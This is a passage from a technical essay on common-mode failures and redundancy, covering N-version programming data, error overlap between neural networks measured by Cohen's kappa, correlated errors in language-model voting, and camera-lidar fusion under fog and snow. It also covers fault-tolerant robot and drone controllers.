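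With so many versions, researchers could estimate the difficulty function from data instead of assuming it. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, a doctoral thesis on the same collection, van der Meulen (2008) plots the function for two problems and finds that a few common bugs largely determine its shape. For the main problem, a short arithmetic exercise with two input numbers, 8,069 people submitted a wrong program at their first attempt. These programs failed in 1,012 different patterns, but only a few were frequent.

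The benefit of a second program depended on how reliable the programs were. Unreliable programs failed almost independently. Among reliable programs, a pair had about a hundredth as many undetected failures as a single program. If their failures had been independent, the reduction would have been much larger, such as a factor of 10,000 for programs that fail once in 10,000 runs.

A hundredfold improvement means that the second program fails in about 1% of the cases where the first fails. That is close to the 1.8% in Knight and Leveson's data, although the two studies used very different problems and programmers, and van der Meulen counted only undetected failures. For small programs of good quality, a beta factor of 0.01 to 0.02 seems a reasonable starting point. This range is an average over pairs, so a project that builds only one pair could get two programs that fail together more often,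 as versions 8 and 20 did.

Pairing programs written in different languages brought little extra benefit across the 60 problems, although the language did affect which mistakes programmers made. They made many different mistakes in C and C++ loops and almost none in the corresponding Pascal loops. *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'* tested other required differences, also on a large population of programs. Some combinations did much better than leaving diversity to chance, but the gains varied. A project therefore cannot assume that adding more differences between its versions will reduce joint failures.

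These programs were short, and the programmers worked unsupervised. Large control programs have many faults in the connections between components, and short exercises do not contain faults of this kind.

### What separately trained models have in common

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun using language models to generate many versions of a program from one specification, which used to cost about N times as much as writing one version. But versions generated by one model may share that model's mistakes. The same problem arises when the channels are themselves trained models, as in learned controllers.

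Suppose the delivery drone carries two networks that find the landing pad, trained by two companies that had no contact with each other. Both companies may have used the same public collection of aerial photographs. If it contains few pictures of fog, both networks will perform poorly in fog. The companies may also have used the same labels. If those labels mark snow-covered pads as empty ground, both networks will learn to overlook those pads, and training on more photographs with the same mistake would reinforce it.

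Developers often start from a network already trained on a large general image collection and retrain it for their own task. Two products that start from the same network may both keep its weaknesses. Similar architectures can also cause shared failures. If both networks shrink the camera image before processing it, a thin cable can disappear from both images.

The training objective can produce a common weakness even in networks that share no data. Training usually minimises the average error over all examples. If fog appears in 1% of them, a network can do badly in fog and still reach a low average error, so training may do little to correct the weakness in either network. The training data serve the same role as the specification given to Knight and Leveson's students, except that nobody can read through the data and remove the ambiguities.

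Two training runs with the same data and design still differ in the random starting values of the weights and often in the order of the examples. Changing only these is called reseeding. It is the easiest form of diversity to produce, but it leaves everything described in the preceding paragraphs unchanged.

### A measure that corrects for accuracy

Two networks that each classify 98% of images correctly might share all of their errors or none. Counting how often they agree does not settle the matter, because accurate networks agree on most images simply by being right. In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), Geirhos and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

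κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two networks agree on an image if both are right about it or both are wrong. A κ of 0 means their errors overlap as much as those of independent networks would, and a κ of 1 means their errors fall on exactly the same images. A negative κ means each network tends to be right where the other is wrong. Geirhos and colleagues used κ to compare networks with people. In an example with 160 line drawings, networks that scored higher on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, did not make errors more like people's.

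The numbers in this worked example come from *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, in which Doran and Reif (2020) tested five small networks on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. In two of the networks, here called F1 and F2, every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The other three, C1, C2 and C3, are convolutional, meaning they detect patterns in small patches of the image. Networks of the same type differ only in how many bits they use for arithmetic.

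For F1 and F2, the results were:

| | F2 right | F2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **F1 right** | 9,815 | 25 |
| **F1 wrong** | 34 | 126 |

The networks agree, in the sense defined above, on 9,815 + 126 = 9,941 images, or 99.41%. F1 is right 98.40% of the time and F2 98.49%, so chance agreement is

0.9840 × 0.9849 + 0.0160 × 0.0151 = 0.9694,

and κ is (0.9941 − 0.9694) / (1 − 0.9694) ≈ 0.81. If the errors were independent, both networks would be wrong on between two and three images, not 126.

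The next table applies the same calculation to other pairs. Its last two columns matter for 2-out-of-2 voting, in which the system accepts an answer only if both networks give it and otherwise passes the decision to a fallback.

| Pair | Errors of each | Both wrong | κ | Same wrong digit | Different digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 and F2 | 160, 151 | 126 | 0.81 | 112 | 73 |
| F1 and C1 | 160, 42 | 25 | 0.24 | 19 | 158 |
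| C1 and C2 | 42, 49 | 24 | 0.53 | 21 | 46 |
| C1 and C3 | 42, 39 | 27 | 0.67 | 24 | 30 |

Measured by κ, the pair with different architectures, F1 and C1, is by far the most diverse, partly because F1 makes almost four times as many errors as C1. κ cannot come near 1 when error rates are so unequal. Even if F1 had been wrong on every input where C1 was, κ would have been only 0.41. The same limit affects versions 8 and 20 of the missile program, which have a κ of 0.51 even though every failure of one was also a failure of the other.

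Counting shared errors directly makes architectural diversity look less useful. Of C1's 42 errors, F1 shared 25, C2 shared 24 and C3 shared 27. F1, a different type of network, shared about as many of C1's errors as the two networks closely related to C1. Engineers comparing channels of unequal quality should therefore report the fraction of the better channel's errors that are shared, alongside κ.

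### What the second network is worth

Pairing about halves the number of undetected errors. On its own, C1 gives 42 wrong answers in 10,000 without any warning. With 2-out-of-2 voting, 21 wrong answers get through when C2 is the partner, and 19 when F1 is. F1 also adds little computing time, taking 8 microseconds per image compared with 328 for C1.

A twofold improvement is poor, however, compared with the hundredfold improvement from a second written program. When both networks were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong digit, which is a common-mode failure in the strict sense and one that voting cannot detect. F1 and F2 matched on 112 of their 126 shared errors, whereas random choices among the nine wrong digits would have matched on about 14.

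The more varied pair, F1 and C1, lets through five fewer errors than C1 and C3, but it also hands over to the fallback 128 more times, because its members disagreed on 158 images rather than 30. This may be a good trade for a drone that can safely hover and try again, but it is a bad one if each handover means an emergency landing in freezing fog.

Some of the easier ways to make networks differ had very little effect. Doran and Reif report that presenting the training images in a different order did not affect the output. An exact copy of a network gave the same answer 10,000 times in a row, so running two copies protects only against hardware errors.

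Doran and Reif also trained two copies of C1's design on 30,000 images each. The networks were right on 99.42% and 99.56% of the test images separately, and on 99.57% when their outputs were summed. One network trained on all 60,000 images reached 99.58%. Doran and Reif regard splitting the data as a promising direction, but they do not report how many errors the two networks shared, which would have shown whether networks trained on different data work better in combination.

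They also rotated the 11 images of the digit 8 that C1's design had failed to recognise. After a rotation of about 20 degrees, the design recognised ten of them. Feeding a network several altered copies of one image might therefore reveal some of its errors. But the test used only images already known to show an 8, so it did not measure how often rotation would turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

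These networks were very small and read clean digits, so better networks may behave differently on harder images. But the 2021 study of redundant perception mentioned earlier found correlated failures even among images of similar difficulty, which suggests that the overlap is not limited to handwritten digits.

### From classifiers to controllers

A controller usually produces a number, such as a rate of descent, where a classifier chooses from a list. Engineers often combine numerical outputs by averaging several networks, a method known as an ensemble. Suppose that each network estimates the drone's height above the pad with a typical error of 1 metre, and that the errors of any two networks have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of N networks, in square metres, is then

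ρ + (1 − ρ)/N.

Averaging five networks reduces the typical error to 0.45 metres if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), but only to 0.92 metres if ρ = 0.8. At ρ = 0.8, no number of networks can bring it below 0.89 metres. Averaging reduces error that differs between networks, such as the effects of random starting weights, but not error they all learned from the same data.

To use κ for a controller, engineers must first decide how large an error counts as a failure and whether to test perception alone or the whole control loop. A controller's mistake moves the aircraft and so changes everything its sensors record afterwards, whereas an image classifier's mistake does not change the next test image. Two controllers can therefore agree on every recorded sensor reading and still fly into different situations. This makes overlap in failures measured on recordings stronger evidence about perception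 than about the whole control loop.

### Votes among language models

Several research groups have studied the errors that language models share, because companies increasingly use models to check each other's work. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) reviews some of the results. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that polling several answers to factual questions can fail to improve on a single answer and can amplify misconceptions that the models share. Turkmen and colleagues found that correlated errors limit the gains from majority voting, so the benefit of adding models levels off. In Code Triangle, a study of generated programs, errors clustered and the programs showed limited diversity, but mixing different models made the results more robust. Of these findings, the last is the most favourable to diversity.

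None of this work concerns flight control, so its numbers should not be applied there, but the mechanism is more general. According to He and Yu, language-model reviewers may share training data and model ancestry, which landing-pad networks can also share. The reviewers may also share prompts, documents and software tools, which have no close equivalent in a small perception network.

He and Yu also distinguish errors that scatter across different answers from errors that concentrate on one wrong answer. Scattered errors prevent a majority, so the system stalls or hands over control. Concentrated errors are the dangerous kind for a drone because they produce a majority for the wrong answer. The digit networks mostly made concentrated errors.

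### Different sensors

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) deals with voters that read the same input. He and Yu measure the smallest number of modelled faults that can reach enough voters to decide the outcome. In a 3-out-of-5 vote, a single outdated data source that feeds three voters reduces this number to one, whichever models the voters use.

On the drone, three networks from three companies that all view the landing site through one camera also score one, because frost on that lens affects all three. Three copies of a single network, each with its own camera and combined by a 2-out-of-3 vote, would score two for lens faults. The copies still share the network's weaknesses, which count toward the score only if the analyst lists them among the possible faults. The same fog can also cover all three lenses. Neither different models nor separate cameras are enough alone,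 and it would be better to pair a camera with a sensor that works on another physical principle.

In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues describe trying such a combination on a golf cart that controlled its own speed. A trained network called YOLO recognised objects in the camera image, and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, was meant to cover the camera's blind spot. In laboratory tests, the lidar sometimes missed obstacles in that blind spot or measured their distance poorly. The team had to move an obstacle before the lidar could detect it. Although the two sensors used different physics, they shared a gap because of where each could see.

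That gap had not appeared in the team's simulator. The simulator also had not shown that the network would often classify a printed panel of the back of a car as a bed, probably because of the white space around the picture. The laboratory was cramped and the team had scaled down the distances, so the problems may be rarer on a road. Still, an estimate of the overlap in failures from the simulation alone would have been too low.

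### Overlap outside the test conditions

The golf cart is one example of distribution shift, and the drone example shows how much a shift can affect κ. Testing the drone's two channels only in fair weather would give a κ of 0, but over the whole year κ is 0.13. Like the beta factor, a single κ describes a pair of channels under the test conditions, and it can be wrong when the weather changes.

For two channels with the same failure probability p, the chance of a joint failure is

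p² + κp(1 − p).

Using κ = 0 from the fair-weather test gives p², the prediction for independent failures, which is 45 times too low for the drone.

Measuring the overlap separately in each stress state avoids this problem. It takes relatively few tests because failures are frequent under stress. If two networks each fail on 20% of foggy images and their failures are independent, about 40 joint failures would be expected in 1,000 such images, with a standard deviation of about 6. A count of 80 would be clear evidence of shared errors. In fair weather, where each network fails on one image in 1,000, only one joint failure would be expected in a million images, so the same comparison would need many millions. The drone's developers would learn more about their redundancy from a few days of filming in fog than from a year of filming in clear weather, provided that the fog they film resembles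 the fog the drone will fly in.

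## Learned controllers when several inputs degrade at once

A camera and a lidar work on different physical principles, but fog degrades both. In many learned systems, a single network combines the data from all the sensors, so its behaviour in fog depends on which combinations of faults its training data included.

### How a network combines its sensors

Sensor fusion merges the measurements of several sensors into one estimate. Engineers write the rules for merging them in a Kalman filter, while a fused perception network learns the rules. One part of the network turns camera images into features, which are numbers that describe local patterns, and another part does the same for the lidar's measured points. The network places both sets of features on a shared overhead map of the surroundings, merges them, and detects objects or lane markings from the result.

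The usual argument for sensor fusion is that each sensor compensates for the others' weaknesses. A camera records colour and texture but measures distance only indirectly. A lidar measures distance accurately but records no colour. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, but in less detail. *Key Safety Design Overview in AI-driven Autonomous Vehicles* (Vyas and Xu, 2024) recommends such diversity as a defence against common-cause failures, using these three sensors as its example, but gives no measurements.

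*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) tested the argument on about 400,000 objects from three public driving datasets, recording which of two sensors, camera or lidar, detected each object. The camera alone detected 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks. If the camera failed, the lidar would therefore miss about one cone in six. These camera-only detections were most common between 10 and 30 metres, where designers usually rely on the lidar.

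### What weather does to each sensor

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Degraded together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Contrast fades with distance | Droplets weaken the beam and return false echoes | Little effect | Camera and lidar |
| Snow | Flakes and snow cover hide objects and markings | Flakes scatter the beam, and wet surfaces reflect less of it | Little effect, unless wet snow sticks to the cover | Camera and lidar, sometimes all three |
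| Heavy rain | Drops and spray blur the image | Drops weaken the beam, and spray returns false echoes | Shorter range and more false echoes | All three, radar usually least |
| Darkness | Dark, noisy image | No effect | No effect | None (camera only) |
| Glare | Overexposed image | Sunlight adds noise and may shorten the range | No effect | Camera, and lidar slightly |

The pattern follows mostly from wavelength. Fog droplets are about 10 micrometres across, larger than the wavelengths of visible light and of a lidar's infrared beam, so they scatter both. Fog hardly affects a car's radar, which uses waves about 4 millimetres long. Raindrops can be millimetres wide, so heavy rain weakens radar too. The radar column and the heavy-rain row are inferred from this physics, because the main benchmarks of combined faults include neither radar nor rain.

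### Benchmarks that damage both sensors

Researchers test fused networks by adding simulated faults to recorded driving data, and several benchmarks for this existed by 2025. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) describes nuScenes-R, which concentrates on structured camera and lidar failures, and MultiCorrupt, which has ten kinds of degradation; tests on it showed that robustness depends strongly on how a network fuses its sensors. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026), which proposes a fusion module for missing or damaged sensor data, also uses MultiCorrupt.

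*MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies 16 kinds of fault to nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. Five kinds affect only the cameras or only the lidar. Another five, including fog and snow, affect both. The remaining six pair a camera fault with a lidar fault. A network's score for each fault is the share of its normal accuracy that it keeps, averaged over the fault's three levels of severity.

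Six object detectors kept between 55% and 67% of their accuracy on average. Losing either camera images or lidar echoes had little effect, but losing both reduced accuracy substantially. The detectors performed about equally well in fog with 300 and 150 metres of visibility but much worse at 50 metres, so an average across fog levels would hide the range in which they fail.

Comparing networks by the share of accuracy they keep under faults can be misleading when they start from different levels. Liu and colleagues also tested four networks that draw maps of lane dividers, road boundaries and crossings. HIMap kept the smallest share of its accuracy, 50.3%, but scored highest on undamaged data, with 74.3 out of 100. Its average under faults was therefore about 37, compared with 35 for MapTR, which kept 55.9% of a lower starting score.

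A second benchmark, from *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (Hao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), tests map networks on 13 kinds of fault and shows how two faults interact. The table uses its results for MapTR. The third column is the product of the shares of its accuracy that MapTR kept under each fault separately. This gives a baseline for two faults that do not make each other worse, though it is only a rule of thumb, since accuracy is not a failure probability.

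| Camera fault (accuracy kept) | Lidar fault (accuracy kept) | Product | Measured with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras fail (78.7%) | Misaligned points (98.5%) | 77.5% | 77.4% |
| Cameras fail (78.7%) | Interference (85.0%) | 66.9% | 58.1% |
| Lost frames (74.8%) | Misaligned points (98.5%) | 73.6% | 73.5% |
| Lost frames (74.8%) | Interference (85.0%) | 63.5% | 54.3% |

Interference from another lidar adds false points to the scene. Combined with a camera fault, it reduced performance by about nine percentage points more than expected from multiplying the single-fault results, perhaps because the network could no longer use the images to reject the false points. Misalignment did not produce this extra loss. Testing each fault alone would not have shown which combinations were dangerous.

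Snow was worse than any of these pairs. MapTR kept 19.6% of its accuracy in simulated snow and 67.9% in fog.

Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. MapTR kept 69.5% on average in Hao and colleagues' test and 55.9% in MSC-Bench. The three extra kinds of fault in MSC-Bench cannot explain the whole gap, because even scores of zero on all three would have lowered the average only to 56.5%. The recipes or the severity levels must differ too. For this reason, *Repair Before You Fuse* treats published scores as context and bases its claims on networks that its team reran under the same conditions.

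### When the network relies on one sensor

A system trained on two sensors can perform worse after losing one than a system trained only on the other. In Hao and colleagues' comparison, MapTR trained on lidar alone reaches an accuracy of 55.6. The version that fuses cameras and lidar reaches 62.5 when both work, but when its cameras fail it keeps only 78.7% of that, or about 49.

Training explains much of this. If both sensors work in every training example, the network can rely on the more useful one and never has to operate with only one. The layers after the merge are also trained only on features from both sensors, so empty or damaged features from one are unfamiliar input and can distort the result even if the other sensor works perfectly. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes how a fault in one sensor can severely degrade the other's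 contribution in this way.

Object detectors tend to rely on lidar, and *LiteFusion* (2025) reports large drops in performance without it. This reliance can persist even after training with missing sensor data. *MambaFusion* (2026) presents a detector trained with sensor data removed at random with a probability of 15%. It keeps 87.9% of its overall detection score without cameras and 79.7% without lidar. For average precision, a narrower measure, the figures are 85.2% and 67.3%.

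Controllers can develop the same dependence. *Beyond Egocentric Limits* (2025) gave a four-legged robot views from its own camera and a remote one. A controller trained without simulated disconnections relied so heavily on the remote view that the robot failed when it lost the signal while going down a step. Training with disconnections taught the controller to shift to the remaining view.

### What randomised training leaves out

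Developers commonly prepare a controller for faults by domain randomisation, which means varying the simulated conditions at random during training. The usual method draws each quantity separately. Suppose that a simulator gives the delivery drone a frosted camera in 10% of training episodes, a blocked airspeed probe in 10% and a weak battery in 10%, all independently. All three faults then coincide in

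0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1% of episodes. If real storms bring all three on 2% of flights, the combination is 20 times as common in use as in training. Each separate fault may still occur at exactly its real rate. The simulator's designers have made the same mistake as the engineer who squares an average failure rate, since they have the averages right and the dependence wrong.

It is better to choose each episode's weather first, and then its faults, than to raise the rate of every fault. The simulator could make 2% of episodes storms with all three faults and, in the other 98%, produce each fault independently with a probability of 8.2%. Each fault would still occur in 10% of episodes, and all three would coincide in about 2%. Designers could also make storms more common than they are in reality. If the faults were instead independent in every episode, each would have to occur in about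 27% of episodes for all three to coincide in 2%. About 61% of episodes would then contain at least one fault, and a controller trained that way might become too cautious in good weather.

Networks can sometimes handle combinations of faults that were rare or absent in training. Hao and colleagues used modality dropout, a training method that sometimes removes the camera's features and sometimes the lidar's, but never both. With this change alone, MapTR kept 64.1% of its accuracy when its cameras failed during lidar interference, compared with 58.1% without dropout, so training on single losses helped with two simultaneous faults. In fog, however, it kept 63.2% with dropout and 67.9% without, and in snow 20.6% with dropout and 19.6% without. Each figure is a share of that version's own accuracy on undamaged data. Training with a missing sensor did not prepare the network for weather in which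 both sensors still deliver data, but of poor quality.

Other published training schemes link some faults but not others. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes training a walking robot with three kinds of terrain map: normal in 60% of episodes, shifted in 30% and useless in 10%. The training also included occasional slippery ground, but the paper describes no link between slippery ground and a bad map. In real snow the two occur together, because the robot builds its map using an estimate of its own position, and slipping feet make that estimate less accurate.

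*CAP* (2026), a study of a humanoid robot, comes closer to simulating a shared cause. A single severity value controls five kinds of image fault, including pixel noise, blocked patches and the loss of whole frames. It also sets how often training hides or scrambles the features the controller receives from the image. But all of these faults affect the same depth camera.

Research on robots with damaged legs has a similar gap. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) tests a power loss in one randomly chosen joint per run. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) includes the simultaneous loss of both hind legs, but as one of four hand-picked cases. None of these schemes draws sensor, motor and battery faults from one shared weather condition.

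### A walking robot that manages without its view

Miki and colleagues' four-legged robot, ANYmal, is the best evidence that training can prepare a controller for losing a major input. ANYmal builds a height map of the ground from lidar or depth cameras. It also senses its own joints and body motion (proprioception).

Training had two stages, both in simulation. First, a "teacher" network learned to walk with perfect knowledge of the terrain. Then a "student" network learned to copy the teacher's actions from its body sensors and a height map with added errors. It also had to reconstruct the true terrain. The student combines its inputs roughly as

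belief = estimate from memory and all sensors + α × features of the height map,

where α is a set of learned factors between 0 and 1. Values near 0 shut out the direct contribution of the map. Nobody wrote a rule for when this should happen.

In one test, the team covered the robot's sensors, so the controller received random noise instead of terrain heights. The robot bumped into the first of two steps, revised its estimate of the ground and climbed. On the way down, it landed hard on its front feet but kept its balance. In another test, it stepped onto a slippery platform. Its sliding feet corrupted the map, and the controller relied on body sensing until the map recovered. The robot also climbed stairs where snow made the steps slippery and the map wrong at the same time.

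The paper reports no falls in any deployment, including a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike and more than 1,700 metres of underground exploration by four robots. Those runs included dust, fog and smoke, though the paper does not report how often the map was useless.

The design works because fog and darkness do not affect joint sensors. The earlier covariance formula implies that two channels fail independently if one of them fails equally often in all conditions. But walking by feel alone is slower and less capable. An earlier controller without a terrain view walked at 0.6 m/s, compared with 1.2 m/s for the new one. Its success rate fell at steps 20 centimetres high, while the new one reliably climbed 30.5 centimetres. A robot that feels its way also cannot detect a cliff before stepping off it, and a drone cannot use this fallback because it does not touch the ground in flight.

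Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, trained a smaller four-legged robot with one depth camera, sometimes masking its teacher network's view of the terrain. The full method also used a gate to shut out bad images. In simulation, under severe image faults on ordinary terrain, the robot crossed 95% to 100% of test sections with the full method, depending on the terrain. It crossed none when trained without the masking, and 73% to 96% with the masking but without the gate. The masking therefore provided most of the benefit, and the gate and its uncertainty estimate added the rest.

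On the real robot, covered lenses, a flashlight and a waving mirror caused no failures in five trials per condition. With heavy motion blur on stairs, the robot succeeded in three of five trials at 0.5 m/s and two of five at 1 m/s. The severe faults in simulation were stronger forms of the training faults, although the gate also rejected two patterns that were absent from training.

Ignoring the camera completely can waste useful information. *CAP* instead reconstructs a clean depth image from a damaged one, and in simulation its humanoid succeeded in 97.9% of trials with heavily damaged depth data. A comparison system that switched between seeing and blind walking succeeded in 80.6% of trials on stairs but in none on platforms, gaps or hurdles, which a robot has to see in advance. The comparison favours *CAP* somewhat, because the main switching system had trained only with ordinary sensor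 noise.

*Blind Dexterity* (2026) removed part of a humanoid's body sensing, training it with only joint sensors and no inertial measurement unit. The robot still walked and recovered from pushes, though less robustly.

Caltech describes a learned drone controller, Neural-Fly for Fault Tolerance, that detects a failed rotor from the aircraft's position and attitude, without a sensor on each rotor, and compensates in less than a second. But it infers the fault from a difference between the intended and estimated flight paths, so a sensor fault that corrupts the estimate could cause a wrong diagnosis.

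In all of these experiments, the inputs that the fallback needed still worked. A drone in freezing fog may have a frosted camera, a blocked airspeed probe and a weakening battery, but no comparable experiment has tested a learned controller with all three problems at once.

### Heat, low voltage and old observations

A network's output describes the world as it was when the sensors took their measurements. A drone flying at 15 m/s travels 1.5 metres during a 100-millisecond delay and 3.75 metres during a 250-millisecond delay. When a processor reaches its temperature limit, it lowers its clock speed to cool down (throttling), which slows every network running on it.

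Roy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat*, simulated a robot that detects objects with a small onboard computer. In their model, the chip settles at the air temperature plus 2 °C for every watt it consumes. The largest detector uses 25 watts, so at an air temperature of 45 °C the chip would reach 95 °C, above its limit of 90 °C. Starting from idle, it reaches the limit in about a minute.

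A robot that always ran the large detector went 12.5 seconds without an on-time result at 45 °C and 91 seconds at 55 °C. Switching to a smaller network once results became slow shortened these gaps to about one second, but the chip still spent 12% of the mission throttled at 45 °C and 36% at 55 °C because the networks chosen earlier had already heated it. A method that forecast the temperature and switched in advance never triggered throttling, but its detections were slightly less accurate.

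The deadline in this simulation was strict, since even a cool chip running the large detector would miss it about half the time. With 25% more time, throttling did little harm. Roy and colleagues chose the thermal values themselves and acknowledge that they are harsher than the conditions in an earlier measurement, in which a Jetson computer in an outdoor enclosure set to 40 °C throttled under a stress test but not while running an ordinary detector.

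Direct measurements show smaller slowdowns. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) ran a model that interprets images and text on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer. The processor began to throttle after 14 to 17 minutes, and the output rate eventually fell by about 24%, so each piece of output took about 31% longer. The same computer with a separate chip for neural networks stayed about 30 °C cooler and did not slow down. A Jetson stayed below 65 °C. Roy and colleagues also cite a study in which outdoor temperatures between 22 and 36 °C changed a Raspberry Pi's throughput by up to 27.7%.

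These figures are for perception and language models. A flight controller with a few thousand weights needs far less computation, so heat is more likely to delay the map of obstacles than the motor commands. The motor commands would then arrive on time but be based on an outdated map.

Measurements of low voltage delaying a network's inference are hard to find. Research on voltage and learned drone control has measured the effect on thrust instead. A voltage regulator normally keeps the processor's supply steady until the battery can no longer support it. The computer may then reset, though some boards reduce their clock speed first.

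In Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren's *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight* (2026), a learned controller with battery voltage as an input flew a 38-gram drone with 15.3% less tracking error than one without it. Both had trained with a simulated battery. *Low Level Control of a Quadrotor with Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had found almost no benefit from giving voltage data to a network that predicted a similar drone's motion, probably because the network's other inputs already reflected the battery's state. The later drone flew close to its thrust limit, where a small loss of thrust matters more. In simulation, the later controller performed worse when its voltage input was replaced with a recording from a different battery condition, so the voltage reading is another input whose failure can degrade control.

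### When actions worsen the next inputs

Each of these problems can worsen the others. A frosted camera gives a poor estimate of the drone's motion, so the controller makes an unnecessary correction. The correction tilts the drone suddenly, which blurs the next image and makes the next estimate worse. Each correction also draws current, which lowers the battery voltage and leaves the motors with less thrust for the next correction.

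A simple model shows how quickly this can escalate. Suppose that each control cycle adds a new position error d and carries over a fraction g of the previous error through the drone's own unnecessary movements:

next error = g × current error + d.

If g is below 1, the error settles at d/(1 − g). In clear air, with d = 0.1 metres and g = 0.5, it settles at 0.2 metres. In freezing fog, d might double to 0.2 metres and g might rise to 0.9. The error would then settle at 2 metres, ten times as much, although the sensors are only twice as inaccurate. If g reaches 1, the error keeps growing until the drone loses control.

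Experiments support individual links in this loop. Of the faults tested, Wang and colleagues' robot handled motion blur worst. *TRACE* (2026) describes how a walking robot moves differently in reality than in simulation, which takes its learned position estimator outside its training conditions and increases the estimator's error. It proposes varying the robot's movements during training so that the estimator meets more kinds of motion. Constant corrections drained the battery of Ercan and Dalkın's iced quadcopter, which is consistent with the energy part of the loop, though the quadcopter flew on conventional software.

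Recorded data cannot reproduce this loop, but a simulator can if its designers model how the parts affect one another. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues' simulator models how motor load affects voltage and how voltage affects thrust. To train a drone for freezing fog, it would also have to model how ice affects motor load and how the drone's movements affect the sharpness of its images.

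## Which steps of redundancy analysis do not carry over to learned controllers

Engineers make seven assumptions when they calculate the benefit of a second channel. They assume that each component has a stable failure rate, that they can list the ways it fails, and that the design shows which causes of failure it shares with its counterpart in the other channel. They take the beta factor, the fraction of failures that affect both components, from experience. They expect their tests to sample the conditions of use and their voter to distinguish agreement between the channels from disagreement. They also assume that the component hasn't changed since they analysed it.

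Conventional software had already weakened all seven premises of redundancy analysis, and learned controllers weaken most of them further. The largest new problem is with voting, because two learned channels can give opposite commands and both be right. The parts of the analysis that cover power, heat, location and sensors mostly still apply.

### A failure rate without wear

Unlike a pump, which may fail to start and then work a minute later, a trained network normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. Its failure rate therefore depends as much on the mix of inputs as on the network.

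*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, describes learning algorithms as fundamentally stochastic and classical ones as essentially deterministic. The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), describes many trained systems as deterministic in use. Both descriptions are correct because chance enters during training and the finished network is fixed.

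This premise was already weak for hand-written programs, which, like networks, fail on the same inputs every time. But a network's failure rate can also change because the correct answer changes while the inputs look the same. TR 5469 calls this concept drift and gives the example of a machine that now runs faster, so workers have to stay farther away from it.

The delivery drone could drift in the same way. Flying at 15 m/s and braking at 5 m/s², it stops in 22.5 metres. With a heavier payload it might brake at only 4 m/s² and need about 28 metres. A network that learned to brake 25 metres from an obstacle would have always stopped in time with the old payload but would hit the obstacle every time with the new one, and so would a second network trained with the old payload. A written controller would have the same fault, but an engineer could find the 25-metre threshold in its code and change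 it, whereas the network has no such line to edit.

### Listing the ways to fail

A pitot tube can block, leak or lose its heater, and an engineer can trace each failure to its effect on the aircraft. The individual weights of a network have no such failure modes, but engineers can list failures at the output instead. A landing-pad detector can miss the pad, report one that does not exist, give the wrong position or produce its output too late. TR 5469 recommends building such lists by applying guide words, as chemical engineers do in hazard studies, to the training data and the learning process as well as to the model. The benefit of a second channel depends on which weather triggers which failure, and even a complete list of failures can leave this out.

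Ashmore and colleagues sort the failures of conventional software by output and by whether they affect one computing branch or all of them. A program may give no output, a wrong output that the system detects, or a wrong output that goes undetected. A watchdog timer can restart a computer that gives no output, and a voter can discard an output that carries an error flag. Ashmore and colleagues rate only extensive testing as a significant benefit against undetected wrong outputs from every branch. They rate diverse designs and diverse input data as a moderate benefit.

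When a network cannot recognise an image, it tends to give a wrong answer instead of no answer because, as Doran and Reif point out, most classifiers have no output that means "don't know". Doran and Reif tried to create such an output by requiring the best score to exceed the second best by a margin. This removed only a few wrong answers and made the network uncertain about more images. The margin needed to remove nearly all the errors was different for each version of the network, so an engineer could not choose one value for all of them.

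The triggers are also harder to list. Conventional software can fail on particular bit patterns, such as the result of a division by zero, or at unusual positions, such as the Equator or the International Date Line. Engineers can test these known cases. A network's answer can change when an image is altered in a way that a person cannot see. Researchers calculate such alterations deliberately and call the results adversarial examples, but TR 5469 warns that ordinary sensor noise or a hardware fault may have a similar effect. It adds that an altered image that causes an error in one network will generally cause errors in networks with other architectures too.

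### Shared causes outside the drawings

Shared training data is harder to find than the shared battery in the drone's fault tree, because a schematic shows the battery's wires to both channels but doesn't show that two networks were trained on the same photographs.

In conventional software, the specification can be a common cause of failure. Ashmore and colleagues describe how separate teams working on flight control for the Boeing 7J7, a project that led to the 777, had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence. Still, an engineer can look for mistakes by reading the specification along with the questions and answers. Engineers cannot check training data this way because, as TR 5469 notes, the data contain no individual statements to which a particular behaviour can be traced.

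Records of each network's origin are a partial substitute. Developers can list the image collections, the labelling instructions, the network that training started from, the simulator and the conversion tools. Any entry that two channels share can go into the fault tree beside the battery. The technical report recommends diversity in teams, labelling rules, training data and problem formulation, among other things. Shared entries show where a joint failure might start, but not how probable it is. Channels that share no entries still may not be independent, since some weaknesses, such as adversarial examples, carry over between networks with different designs.

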